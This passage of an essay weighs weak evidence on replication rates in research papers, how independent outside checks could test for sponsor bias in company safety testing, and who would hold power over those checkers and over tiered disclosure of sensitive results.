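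The conclusion may well be true, but this is weak evidence for it. One person coded all ten papers, and a range that reaches 27.8% is compatible with more than a quarter of papers having been verified. Other researchers also usually replicate a finding after reading about it, so a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself, and even a field that checked everything might score close to zero. It would be better to choose papers two or three years old and look for later attempts to replicate them.

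Independent checks would help distinguish between the rival explanations. Sponsor bias would become a less likely explanation if outside teams with full access repeated a company's tests and found the same dangers, and a more likely one if they kept finding dangers the company had missed, mostly in its most profitable products. Checks could also show whether research on a danger increases with the danger itself or with somebody's interest in it.

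They would not remove power from the research. Somebody has to give the checkers access, pay them and decide which of them are qualified, as the Commission is now trying to do. Navaie's code includes four levels of disclosure for results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full, and somebody would have to decide which level applies. In the cryptography case, the companies and the government are making that decision together, and most of the people who could check the findings already know them.
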